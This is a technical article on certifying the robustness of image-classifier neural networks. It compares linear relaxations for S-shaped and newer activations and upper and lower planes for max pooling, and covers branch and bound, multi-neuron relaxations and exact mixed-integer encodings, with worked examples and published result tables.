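A relaxation is neuron-wise tightest if it encloses the smallest possible area around the activation. The area under a line ax + b from l to u is (u − l)(am + b), where m is the midpoint of the range. The best upper line is therefore the sound line with the lowest value at the midpoint, and the best lower line is the sound line with the highest value there. If the tangent at the midpoint is sound, it is the best line. Otherwise, the best line is a sound one that meets the curve on both sides of the midpoint. The two sigmoid lines above are neuron-wise tightest.

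*Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) proves that the lines also minimise the volume enclosed around the outputs of one further layer of weights. However, a certificate depends on the worst value at the end of the whole network, not on this volume.

*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with two sigmoids, each with input range [−2, 2]. With the smallest-area lines, the verifier bounds the margin between −0.079 and 6.073, so it can't prove robustness. The tangents at the two ends of the range enclose about six times as much area, but they tighten the bounds to 0.177 and 5.817, which proves robustness.

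The extreme values explain this. At x = 2, the smallest-area upper line reaches 0.935, while the sigmoid and its tangent at that point both equal 0.881. The tangent is much looser in the middle of the range, but that doesn't matter if the worst case lies at the end.

The choice of lines would matter in another network, such as one whose output is σ(x) − 0.2x, where σ is the sigmoid. On [−2, 2], the true minimum of this output is 0.469. The smallest-area lines give a lower bound of 0.465, while the end-point tangents give only 0.139 because their slopes are too small to cancel the −0.2x term.

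Zhang and colleagues call a relaxation network-wise tightest if it gives the tightest bounds on the network's outputs. Finding one is in general a non-convex optimisation problem, but they solve it for networks whose weights are all non-negative. In such a network, raising a pixel never lowers any later value, so under l∞ perturbations every hidden value is largest at the same image. Upper lines that touch the activation curve at the top of each neuron's input range are exact at that image. Their verifier, Newise, improved certified radii by up to 251% where they could prove its lines tightest.

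### Comparing four sets of lines

Four verifiers for S-shaped activations differ mainly in where they place their tangents:

- VeriNet uses the smallest-area lines.
- DeepCert uses a tangent parallel to the chord when the range lies on one side of zero.
- Newise tries to keep the output range of each neuron narrow.
- Ti-Lin, the verifier that Xiao and colleagues propose, uses the value that the neuron takes on the unaltered image in place of the midpoint.

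VeriNet and DeepCert often use almost the same line. For the sigmoid on [0, 2], VeriNet's tangent touches the curve at 1 and DeepCert's at 1.07. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on 20 networks. VeriNet certified the larger average radius on 13 and DeepCert on seven, and the two averages never differed by more than 3%.

Xiao and colleagues built all four sets of lines into CNN-Cert, so differences in radius come from the lines alone. The table gives certified l∞ radii, averaged over ten test images, for MNIST networks with five 3 × 3 filters per layer.

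| Network | DeepCert | VeriNet | Newise | Ti-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 layers | 0.0359 | 0.0359 | 0.0372 | 0.0361 |
| Sigmoid, 6 layers | 0.0360 | 0.0302 | 0.0290 | 0.0365 |
| Sigmoid, 7 layers | 0.0619 | 0.0626 | 0.0687 | 0.0632 |
| Sigmoid, 8 layers | 0.0434 | 0.0439 | 0.0468 | 0.0443 |
| Tanh, 4 layers | 0.0102 | 0.0101 | 0.0090 | 0.0101 |
| Tanh, 6 layers | 0.0090 | 0.0082 | 0.0070 | 0.0090 |
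| Tanh, 8 layers | 0.0096 | 0.0097 | 0.0080 | 0.0097 |

VeriNet's bounds have the smallest area, but they don't give the largest radius in any row, and on the six-layer sigmoid network VeriNet's radius is 16% below DeepCert's. Ti-Lin is the most consistent, but its lead over the better of DeepCert and VeriNet is about 1% or less in every row.

Newise does best on most of the sigmoid networks and worst on all the tanh networks. Xiao and colleagues suggest that training a sigmoid network tends to produce non-negative weights, because sigmoid outputs are never negative. Such weights would suit Newise, but the comparison doesn't test their suggestion.

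The ranking of the methods also depends on the norm. On the four-layer sigmoid network, Newise certifies a 3% larger radius than Ti-Lin under l∞, but an 11% smaller one under l2 and a 14% smaller one under l1. A likely reason is that under l2 and l1 the hidden values reach their maxima at different images, so linear bounds that are exact at the ends of the ranges help less.

On deep CIFAR-10 networks, the choice of linear bounds hardly matters under l∞. For a seven-layer tanh network, DeepCert, VeriNet and Ti-Lin all certified a robustness bound of 0.00078, and Newise certified 0.00077.

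### Why certified radii can't rank the activations

Boopathy and colleagues also used CNN-Cert to compare networks with different activation functions. The table gives average certified l∞ radii. LeNet is a small, classic design with pooling layers, and ResNet-k has k residual blocks.

| Network | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh | Arctan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4-layer CNN | 0.0492 | 0.0654 | 0.0223 | 0.0218 |
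| MNIST, 8-layer CNN | 0.0237 | 0.0841 | 0.0124 | 0.0109 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.0120 | 0.0124 | 0.0170 | 0.0153 |
| MNIST, ResNet-2 | 0.0197 | 0.0063 | 0.0274 | 0.0130 |
| MNIST, ResNet-3 | 0.0202 | 0.0042 | 0.0058 | 0.0048 |
| MNIST, ResNet-5 | 0.0062 | 0.0110 | 0.0081 | 0.0075 |
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer CNN | 0.0042 | omitted | 0.0067 | 0.0083 |

Each activation has the largest radius in at least one row. The sigmoid's radius is much larger than the others' on the eight-layer CNN and much smaller on ResNet-3.

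Every entry comes from a separately trained network with its own weights. Tanh is a shifted and rescaled sigmoid, tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, so in a plain convolutional network without padding, one can replace every tanh with a sigmoid, adjust the weights and biases, and get exactly the same outputs. On the eight-layer CNN, the sigmoid's radius is nearly seven times the tanh's. This gap must therefore come from the weights or the verifier's linear bounds, not from the shape of the curve. The choice of activation may still influence which weights training finds, but one network per case is too few to tell.

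Results for the same design also vary between studies. Boopathy and colleagues certified a bound of 0.0841 for an eight-layer sigmoid network with five filters per layer. Xiao and colleagues trained the same design for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of ten, and certified at most 0.047 with any of their four sets of lines.

Accuracy is another complication, because a network whose output barely changes with its input can have a large certified radius and still be useless. Boopathy and colleagues omitted the seven-layer sigmoid networks because those networks classified test images poorly.

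The choice of linear bounds can even reverse which activation function gets the larger certified radius. On the eight-layer networks, CROWN's bounds gave a radius of 0.0051 for tanh and 0.0067 for arctan, while CNN-Cert's more accurate bounds gave 0.0124 and 0.0109. Boopathy and colleagues list no attack bounds for the sigmoid, tanh and arctan networks, so there is no upper limit for estimating how far each certified radius falls below the true one.

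### Bounding many ReLUs together

All the linear bounds so far treat each activation separately, which is why bound propagation is loose under l2 perturbations. SDP-CROWN instead bounds a whole layer of ReLUs together over an l2 ball.

Take the function −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) over all points within l2 distance 1 of zero. Each input ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper line for each ReLU is ½x + ½. Ordinary bound propagation subtracts both lines and gets the lower bound

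−½x₁ − ½x₂ − 1.

This bound touches the function only where both inputs are 1 or −1, and those points lie outside the ball. Within the ball, the constant can rise from −1 to −0.707 without the bound crossing the function. This raises the proved minimum from −1.707 to −1.414, which is the true minimum.

SDP-CROWN makes this correction for any number of ReLUs. It takes the slopes g from ordinary bound propagation and computes a new constant h. For a ball of radius ρ around x̂, and with c as the weights that multiply the ReLUs, Chiu and colleagues prove that

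c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x + h, with h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ],

where ‖·‖ is the l2 norm and φᵢ is the smallest of cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ and 0. The bound holds for every positive λ, so the verifier can tune λ by gradient steps along with the slopes. The example has c = (−1, −1) and g = (−½, −½), and the best λ is 0.707.

The formula comes from a semidefinite program, but the verifier never has to solve one. Earlier semidefinite methods tracked how every pair of neurons varies together, and their running time grew with the cube of the number of neurons. SDP-CROWN adds only one number, λ, per layer.

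For a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, the constant shrinks by a factor of up to √n, where n is the number of ReLUs. In the example this factor is √2, and with 100 ReLUs it could be up to 10. Chiu and colleagues have no such formula for deeper networks or other centres, so they measured the gain. The table gives certified accuracy in percent on 200 images per network. "Lipschitz" refers to the bound obtained by multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, and the last column is the upper limit set by attacks.

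| Network | l2 radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Lipschitz | SDP-CROWN | Limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 1.5 | 36 | 29 | 32.5 | 54 |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 77 | 79.5 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 24.5 | 35.5 | 36.5 | 42.5 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 2.5 | 5 | 47.5 | 63.5 | 72.5 |

SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image on the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge network, which has about 65,000 neurons. Chiu and colleagues trained all these networks to have small Lipschitz constants, which helps explain why the simple Lipschitz product does so well. On the small fully connected network, β-CROWN's branch and bound beat SDP-CROWN. A full semidefinite method reached 53% there, almost the limit, but it took about 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for the other networks.

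### Lines for any activation

Newer activations such as GELU, Swish and Mish are neither piecewise linear nor S-shaped. Until recently, researchers had to work out lines for each one by hand or break it into simpler operations. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, present a general method called SLiR. It fixes a slope a and shifts the line up until it clears the curve:

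b(a) = max over x in [l, u] of f(x) − ax.

The line ax + b(a) is then a sound upper line for any slope a, and replacing the maximum with the minimum gives a lower line. Both the maximum and the minimum can occur only at an end of the range or where the curve has slope a. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2] with slope 0.2, the curve has this slope at about x = ±0.96. Checking these points and the ends gives the upper line 0.2x + 0.531 and the lower line 0.2x + 0.469. The lower line gives the exact minimum of σ(x) − 0.2x, while the smallest-area lines gave a slightly looser bound.

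For functions with no formula for these points, SLiR encloses the curve between two chains of straight segments and uses those instead. It builds the chains once, before adjusting slopes, because rebuilding them at each step would take too long. It also limits the search to slopes that can give a tight line. For a ReLU whose input range crosses zero, every lower slope from 0 to 1 qualifies. For other activations, the interval is often much narrower and depends on the input range.

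The benefit of optimising the lines depends on how good they were to begin with. Kern and colleagues tested fully connected MNIST networks on 100 images with l∞ changes of up to 8/255. On a tanh network, optimisation raised the number of images certified from 10 to 20 for α-CROWN and from 16 to 21 for SLiR. On a sigmoid network, both methods certified 33 images after optimisation.

The differences were much larger for convolutional MNIST networks with newer activations. For Mish, SLiR certified 66 images and α-CROWN only 6, because α-CROWN splits the function into many simple operations and relaxes each one separately. For Swish, SLiR certified 76 and α-CROWN 47. The counts were closer for GELU, at 75 and 70, where α-CROWN uses hand-designed linear bounds. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 1/255, there are still large gaps between the number of images certified and the number on which attacks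 failed. For GELU, SLiR certified 21 images, but attacks failed on 60.

### Branch and bound for curved activations

In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) developed branch and bound for ReLU networks, including convolutional ones. Zero is the natural place to split a ReLU's input range because the function is exactly linear on either side. On [−1, 3], one split reduces the area between the linear bounds from 2 to 0.

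Splitting the input range of a curved activation leaves each piece curved, so there is still a gap between its linear bounds. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], splitting at zero reduces the smallest possible area between the bounds only from about 0.22 to 0.16. A ReLU network has a finite number of on/off patterns to check, but a verifier could keep splitting a sigmoid's input range forever. The verifier may need a huge number of splits if the true minimum margin is very close to zero.

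The position of the split also matters. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, which computes good positions in advance. For many possible ranges, it finds the split that minimises the total area enclosed by the linear bounds on the two sides, and stores it in a table. During verification, it uses the split stored for the closest range. Since enclosed area is only a rough guide to the final bound, the stored split may not be best for a particular network.

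GenBaB also needs a way to choose which neuron to split. Recomputing the whole bound for every candidate would be too slow, so it uses existing linear bounds to estimate how much each split would help. On a fully connected network with sine activations, which bend repeatedly, branching raised the share of verified cases from 4% to 60%. GenBaB also handles sigmoid, tanh and GELU networks and is part of α,β-CROWN.

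## Linear bounds for pooling layers

Average pooling is a convolution with fixed, equal weights, so bound propagation can substitute through it exactly, without relaxation. As with other convolutions, this can give tighter bounds than combining ranges. In the earlier example with the filter (2, −1), averaging the ranges of the first two outputs gives a bound of 0.3 on how far their mean can move. Substituting the inputs gives the mean as x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₃, which can move by only 0.2.

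Max pooling needs a relaxation unless one input is always the largest because its lower limit is at least as high as every other input's upper limit. The relaxation bounds the maximum from above and below with two linear functions of all the inputs in the window. These functions are planes when the window has two inputs, and we call them planes for larger windows too.

### Planes above and below a maximum

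Let the inputs be x₁ to xₙ, with xᵢ between lᵢ and uᵢ. The lower plane is easier to find than the upper one. The maximum is at least as large as every input, so any single input or weighted average of the inputs is a sound lower bound.

For the upper plane, the main published methods all use the form

U(x) = c + Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − lᵢ), with aᵢ = max(0, uᵢ − c)/(uᵢ − lᵢ),

where the constant c is at least as large as every lower limit. To see that U is sound, suppose xₖ is the largest input. No term in the sum is negative, so U(x) is at least c + aₖ(xₖ − lₖ). That expression is at least lₖ when xₖ = lₖ and at least uₖ when xₖ = uₖ. Since it is linear in between, it never falls below xₖ.

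The methods differ in their choice of c.

**CNN-Cert.** Boopathy and colleagues set c to a value γ, starting from

γ₀ = (Σ uᵢ/(uᵢ − lᵢ) − 1) / Σ 1/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

With this value the coefficients aᵢ add up to 1, so raising every input by the same amount raises the plane by that amount, just as it raises the maximum. If γ₀ is below the largest lower limit or above the smallest upper limit, CNN-Cert moves it to that limit. The verifier must first drop any input that can never be the largest, because otherwise the largest lower limit can exceed the smallest upper limit, and the plane can cross the maximum instead of bounding it.

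**Ti-Lin.** Xiao and colleagues distinguish four cases. Let i, j and k be the inputs with the largest, second-largest and third-largest upper limits.

| Case | Condition | Upper plane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lᵢ is the largest lower limit and lᵢ ≥ uⱼ | xᵢ |
| 2 | lᵢ is the largest lower limit and uⱼ > lᵢ ≥ uₖ | xᵢ + (uⱼ − lᵢ)/(uⱼ − lⱼ) · (xⱼ − lⱼ) |
| 3 | lⱼ is the largest lower limit and lⱼ ≥ uₖ | xⱼ + (uᵢ − lⱼ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ) · (xᵢ − lᵢ) |
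| 4 | all other windows | uₖ + (uᵢ − uₖ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ) · (xᵢ − lᵢ) + (uⱼ − uₖ)/(uⱼ − lⱼ) · (xⱼ − lⱼ) |

In every case, c is the largest lower limit or the third-largest upper limit, whichever is larger. A window with two inputs has no third-largest upper limit, so c is the largest lower limit.

**MaxLin.** Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, propose a plane that depends on at most one input. If xᵢ is always the largest, the plane is xᵢ. Otherwise it is

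uⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ) · (xᵢ − lᵢ),

so c is the second-largest upper limit.

DeepPoly, a bound-propagation verifier from 2019, uses xᵢ as the bound when input xᵢ is always the largest in the pooling window. Otherwise, its upper bound is a constant equal to the largest upper limit among the window's inputs.

Ti-Lin and MaxLin both use the input with the largest midpoint as the lower plane, while DeepPoly uses the input with the largest lower limit. For example, if x₁ lies between 0 and 0.2 and x₂ between −0.2 and 1, DeepPoly picks x₁ and the other two pick x₂. On average x₂ is much closer to the maximum, but using it guarantees only that the maximum is at least −0.2, while using x₁ guarantees that it is at least 0.

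All four rules involve little more than sorting the limits. 3DCertify, a verifier for 3D point cloud classifiers, instead enumerates candidate upper planes and picks the best, which takes longer.

### The same window under each rule

Suppose x₁ lies between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −0.6 and 1.4. Both ranges have width 2, so for CNN-Cert, γ₀ = (0.5 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.2. The coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4 and (1.4 − 0.2)/2 = 0.6. Because x₂ has the larger upper and lower limits, case 2 of Ti-Lin applies and c = −0.6. For MaxLin, c = 1.

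| Method | Upper plane | At (−1, −0.6) | At the centre (0, 0.4) | At (1, 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Cert | 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 0.96 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Ti-Lin | 0.8x₁ + x₂ + 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| MaxLin | 0.2x₂ + 1.12 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| DeepPoly | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| True maximum | | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Ti-Lin's plane is exact where both inputs are lowest and far too high where both are highest. The reverse is true of MaxLin's plane. CNN-Cert's plane is the average of these two planes. At the remaining corners, (1, −0.6) and (−1, 1.4), all three planes equal the true maximum. DeepPoly's constant is never below MaxLin's plane, so MaxLin's upper bound is better for this window.

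For four inputs that each lie between 0 and 1, Ti-Lin, MaxLin and DeepPoly all give the constant upper bound 1. CNN-Cert has γ₀ = (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75 and gives ¼(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + 0.75, which is 1.25 at the centre and 1.75 where all inputs are 1. The maximum of four numbers drawn uniformly at random from this range averages 0.8. CNN-Cert's bound is tighter than the constant 1 only where the four inputs add up to less than 1.

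The planes differ again when the upper limits are unequal. With lower limits of 0 and upper limits of 4, 3, 2 and 1, Ti-Lin's fourth case gives ½x₁ + ⅓x₂ + 2 and MaxLin gives ¼x₁ + 3. Both equal 3.5 at the centre, but at the top Ti-Lin's plane reaches 5 and MaxLin's reaches 4. CNN-Cert needs a constant of 1 instead of 1.44, and its plane is 4 at the centre and 7 at the top.

### Why volume can't choose between the planes

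Ti-Lin's upper plane is neuron-wise tightest, with volume taking the place of area. The proof extends the midpoint argument for activation functions to several inputs. Over a box of inputs, the average value of xᵢ is its midpoint mᵢ, so the integral of any plane a·x + b is

(volume of the box) × (a·m + b).

The volume between an upper plane U and a lower plane L over a box is the volume of the box times U(m) − L(m), where m is the centre of the box. Changing the slope of either plane without changing its value at m therefore leaves the volume the same.

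No sound upper plane can have a centre value below ½(uᵢ + uⱼ), where uᵢ and uⱼ are the two largest upper limits. Take the corner of the box where xᵢ is at its upper limit and every other input is at its lower limit, and then the opposite corner. The true maximum is at least uᵢ at one corner and at least uⱼ at the other. The centre lies halfway between them, so the plane's value there is the mean of its values at the two corners, which is at least ½(uᵢ + uⱼ). (If xᵢ is always the largest input, the same argument gives its midpoint.)

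Substitution shows that Ti-Lin and MaxLin both reach this limit. At the centre, each xᵢ − lᵢ is half the width of its range, so

U(m) = c + ½ Σ max(0, uᵢ − c).

If c lies between the third-largest and second-largest upper limits, only two terms of the sum remain and c cancels, so U(m) = c + ½(uᵢ − c) + ½(uⱼ − c) = ½(uᵢ + uⱼ). Ti-Lin uses the lowest c in this range and MaxLin the highest, and every c in the range gives a plane with the same volume. If c is lower, at least three terms remain and the centre value rises, which is why CNN-Cert does worse on the windows with four inputs. With two inputs, it ties with the others.

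The lower plane's value at the centre can't exceed the maximum of the midpoints. The input with the largest midpoint reaches that value, so using it as the lower plane is the neuron-wise tightest choice. In the first example this input is x₂, and the volume between it and any of the three tied upper planes is 4 × (1.2 − 0.4) = 3.2.

As with activation functions, the better plane depends on what the network computes next. For two inputs between 0 and 1, Ti-Lin's upper plane is x₁ + x₂ and MaxLin's is 1. Consider two possible outputs, both with a true minimum of 0.2:

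| Output | Proved minimum with Ti-Lin | Proved minimum with MaxLin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 − max(x₁, x₂) | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| x₁ + x₂ + 0.2 − max(x₁, x₂) | 0.2 | −0.8 |

In the first output nothing cancels, so only the plane's highest value matters, and the highest value of MaxLin's plane is exact. In the second output, which could arise from a shortcut around the pooling layer, Ti-Lin's plane cancels x₁ + x₂ completely. α,β-CROWN adjusts its max-pooling bounds during verification, which takes longer than using a fixed rule.

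### Pooling after a relaxed activation

Max pooling usually follows an activation, which the verifier may already have relaxed, so Xiao and colleagues designed MaxLin for the two layers together. They call a bound block-wise tightest if it encloses the smallest possible volume when written in terms of the activation's inputs. They state as a theorem that MaxLin's upper plane is block-wise tightest when the activation is a ReLU whose upper bound is the usual line u(y − l)/(u − l), where y is the ReLU's input.

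The volume of the block again depends on one value, the combined upper bound at the centre. The ReLU's upper line equals u/2 at the midpoint of the range from l to u, so the combined bound there is the pooling plane's value at (u₁/2, …, uₙ/2).

The published proof assumes that the plane's value at (u₁/2, …, uₙ/2) is half its value at (u₁, …, uₙ). This is true only for a plane without a constant term, and MaxLin's plane usually has one. A direct calculation supports the theorem but also shows that MaxLin's plane isn't always the only block-wise tightest one. If the verifier's bounds on each ReLU output are 0 and uᵢ, the point (u₁/2, …, uₙ/2) is the centre of the pooling window's box. The Ti-Lin and MaxLin planes have the same value there, so both are block-wise tightest.

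For example, two ReLUs with the input ranges used above, −1 to 1 and −0.6 to 1.4, have outputs between 0 and 1 and between 0 and 1.4. Ti-Lin's pooling plane is x₁ + x₂, and substituting the ReLUs' upper lines gives 0.5y₁ + 0.7y₂ + 0.92. The same substitution turns MaxLin's plane into 0.2y₂ + 1.12. Both equal 1.2 at the centre of the input ranges, (0, 0.4).

MaxLin gains an advantage when the pooling ranges extend below zero. This can happen if the verifier uses y as the ReLU's lower line and takes the output's lower limit from that line. The two pooling ranges are then −1 to 1 and −0.6 to 1.4, although no ReLU output is ever negative. The ReLUs' upper lines still give 0.5 and 0.7 at the centre of their input ranges, but the point (0.5, 0.7) now lies above the centre of the pooling box. At that point, MaxLin's plane equals 1.26, CNN-Cert's 1.58 and Ti-Lin's 1.9. MaxLin's value is the lowest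 because a flatter plane rises less when the activation bounds push its inputs upwards.

The same effect can occur with S-shaped activations. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the smallest-area upper line is 0.527 at the midpoint, slightly above 0.5, the middle of the output range. Xiao and colleagues measured the average volume of blocks with 2 × 2 windows and random input limits between −10 and 10. MaxLin's volume was the smallest of five methods for both ReLU and sigmoid. In their tests with bound propagation, MaxLin also usually certified larger radii than the others.

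Xiao and colleagues' later Ti-Lin paper argues that the advantage reverses under branch and bound. Once the verifier splits a ReLU into its on and off cases, the upper bound is exactly y in the on case and exactly 0 in the off case. This leaves no activation slack for MaxLin to limit, and Ti-Lin's plane is block-wise tightest as well.

Volume explains only part of this. It doesn't explain why Ti-Lin overtakes MaxLin, because the two planes tie on volume when the ReLUs are exact and the ranges are correct. Another explanation is that Ti-Lin's plane usually keeps two inputs where MaxLin's keeps one, which gives later layers more to cancel, as in the second output of the small table. Xiao and colleagues don't test this explanation, but on one convolutional network they found that MaxLin's lower bound on the margin was higher before any splitting and Ti-Lin's was much higher after several rounds.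 They also combined the methods in Hybrid-Lin, which uses Ti-Lin's plane where all the ReLUs in a window are exact and MaxLin's elsewhere. Hybrid-Lin's bounds were consistently at least as tight as MaxLin's.

### Rewriting max pooling with ReLUs

A verifier that handles only ReLUs can still verify max pooling by using the identity mentioned earlier,

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

A window of four values becomes the tree max(max(x₁, x₂), max(x₃, x₄)). A window of n values needs n − 1 ReLUs, arranged in about log₂ n levels. A 2 × 2 window needs three ReLUs in two levels, and a 3 × 3 window needs eight in four levels.

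*A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this tree in a verifier for global robustness, which limits how much the output can change between any two nearby inputs rather than around one chosen image. The verifier tracks the differences between two copies of the network. The change in a maximum depends on the values in the window as well as on how much they change, so it is awkward to bound directly. The change in a ReLU is easier to bound because it always lies between zero and the change in the ReLU's input.

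The rewriting also lets branch and bound handle the pooling layer with its existing ReLU splits. Splitting on the sign of a − b determines which value is larger. Once the verifier has settled all three comparisons in a 2 × 2 window, the window's output is linear.

The first drawback is a larger network. Pooling one 28 × 28 feature map over 2 × 2 windows produces 196 values and so adds 588 ReLUs. Each ReLU needs its own input range, which requires another backward pass.

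The bounds also get looser with each level. For two inputs with overlapping ranges, relaxing the single ReLU gives exactly CNN-Cert's plane. In the first example, x₁ − x₂ lies between −2.4 and 1.6, so the ReLU's upper line is 0.4(x₁ − x₂) + 0.96, and adding x₂ gives 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 0.96. With four inputs between 0 and 1, each pair has the upper bound ½(sum of the pair) + ½, which reaches 1.5. The difference between the two pairs then seems to range from −1.5 to 1.5, and the second level gives

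max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) ≤ ¼(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + 1.25.

This is 1.75 at the centre and 2.25 at the top, compared with a constant 1 for Ti-Lin and MaxLin. Xiao and colleagues found that the rewriting made verification slower and less precise, even in verifiers with strong methods for ReLUs.

### What single-neuron relaxations can't express

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no finite ReLU network computing max(x, y) completely avoids this loss under the triangle relaxation. This relaxation bounds each ReLU above by a line and below by both 0 and x, and no convex relaxation that treats each ReLU separately is tighter. For every such network, there is a box of inputs on which the computed minimum or maximum differs from the true one.

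The proof has three steps:

1. A finite ReLU network divides its inputs into finitely many regions on which it is linear. Some point on the line x = y therefore has a small square around it in which every ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on that line.
2. Within the square, Baader and colleagues collapse the network layer by layer into the form b + wₓx + w_y y + αReLU(x − y). Each replacement keeps the bounds at least as tight as before.
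3. The only function of this form that equals the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y). On the box where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its upper bound is 1.5, and the true maximum is 1.

The maximum is convex and never falls when an input rises, so the theorem implies that not every two-input piecewise linear function with these properties can be encoded precisely. The exact range of such a function over a box can be found without any relaxation by evaluating it at the lowest and highest corners. For functions of one input, Baader and colleagues show that ReLU networks can express every convex piecewise linear function precisely under the triangle relaxation.

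The requirement that the bounds hold on every box is essential, because a network can meet it on a single box by clipping its own output. Let m = y + ReLU(x − y), which is the maximum of x and y. For inputs between 0 and 1, the network 1 − ReLU(1 − m) also computes the maximum, and its bounds are exactly 0 and 1. But for inputs between 0 and 0.5, the clipping has no effect, and the upper bound is 0.75 instead of 0.5.

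The theorem also doesn't rule out approximation. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for any continuous function and any tolerance, some ReLU network has interval bounds within that tolerance on every box, though the network may have to be very large. The theorem doesn't cover verifiers that bound max pooling as its own layer. MaxLin's upper plane and DeepPoly's constant never exceed the largest upper limit of the window's inputs, so both give the exact upper limit for a single window whose inputs vary independently.

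### What multi-neuron relaxations change

A multi-neuron relaxation bounds several values of a layer together. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that a weak form of it is enough to bound the maximum. This form uses the smallest convex region that contains every possible combination of one ReLU output and all the inputs to its layer.

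For two inputs between 0 and 1, the layer before the ReLU computes a = x₁ − x₂ and passes on b = x₂. The triangle relaxation looks only at a, and its upper bound is ReLU(a) ≤ ½a + ½. The multi-neuron relaxation also takes into account that a can be large only if b is small, and gives two upper bounds:

ReLU(a) ≤ 1 − b and ReLU(a) ≤ a + b.

Adding x₂ to both sides turns them into max(x₁, x₂) ≤ 1 and max(x₁, x₂) ≤ x₁ + x₂. The highest possible value is now 1, which is exact. These two bounds are also MaxLin's and Ti-Lin's planes for this window. A verifier that kept both would have the tightest convex upper bound on the maximum, but ordinary bound propagation carries only one plane backwards. Mao and colleagues repeat the step to get exact bounds for any number of inputs between 0 and 1.

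The bound depends on the details of the relaxation. An early method, k-ReLU, considers only ReLUs whose inputs can change sign, together with those inputs. The example has only one such ReLU, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation and gives a bound of 1.5 for any k.

Exact bounds on one pooling window don't guarantee exact bounds on the whole network. Mao and colleagues prove that even with the tightest convex relaxation of each layer, the error in the network's bounds can be arbitrarily large for some ReLU networks. In their example, the first layer of a two-input network can output the pairs (v₁, v₂) = (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not their midpoint (1, 1). Any convex region that contains the first two points also contains the midpoint. If the rest of the network computes |v₁ − 1| + |v₂ − 1|, the true minimum is 1 but the relaxation allows 0. Multiplying the output by a large enough constant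 makes this error as large as desired.

Relaxing several layers jointly removes the problem only if the relaxation covers the whole network. If it covers any smaller fixed fraction of the layers, Mao and colleagues can construct a deeper network on which the error is again arbitrarily large. They conclude that a complete verifier needs something besides convex relaxation, such as branch and bound. They also prove that, in the worst case, branch and bound needs no more subproblems with the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation than with a single-neuron relaxation.

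Multi-neuron bounds can reduce the number of subproblems, but each bound takes longer to compute, so the verifier may not be faster overall. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) computes these bounds for only a small set of neurons, chosen with the rules that branch and bound uses to pick neurons for splitting. With this method, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more test cases in 17% less time. The test networks were fully connected, so it isn't clear how much the method would help with pooling windows.

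### An exact encoding

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can represent max pooling without any error. For an output y = max(x₁, …, xₙ), give each input a variable zᵢ that must be 0 or 1, and require

- y ≥ xᵢ for every i,
- y ≤ xᵢ + Mᵢ(1 − zᵢ) for every i,
- z₁ + … + zₙ = 1,

where Mᵢ is the largest upper limit among the other inputs minus lᵢ. Exactly one zᵢ equals 1. For that input, the first two constraints force y = xᵢ, and the first constraint for the other inputs ensures that none of them is larger. Where zᵢ = 0, the constant Mᵢ is large enough that the second constraint never excludes a correct value of y. Inputs that can never be the largest need no variable at all.

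In the first example, M₁ = 1.4 + 1 = 2.4 and M₂ = 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so the upper constraints are y ≤ x₁ + 2.4(1 − z₁) and y ≤ x₂ + 1.6(1 − z₂). If z₁ = 1, they reduce to y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ x₂ + 1.6.

The difficulty lies in the whole-number variables. Solvers usually begin by letting each zᵢ take any value between 0 and 1. Multiplying the two constraints by 0.4 and 0.6 and adding them then gives

y ≤ 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 0.96,

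which is CNN-Cert's plane once more. For four inputs between 0 and 1, the same step gives CNN-Cert's plane for that window. The solver closes the remaining gap by branching on the zᵢ. Each 2 × 2 window has up to four possible largest inputs, so the 196 windows of a single 28 × 28 feature map allow up to 4¹⁹⁶ combinations, although tight ranges can rule out most of them in advance.

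## Certified results on networks with max pooling

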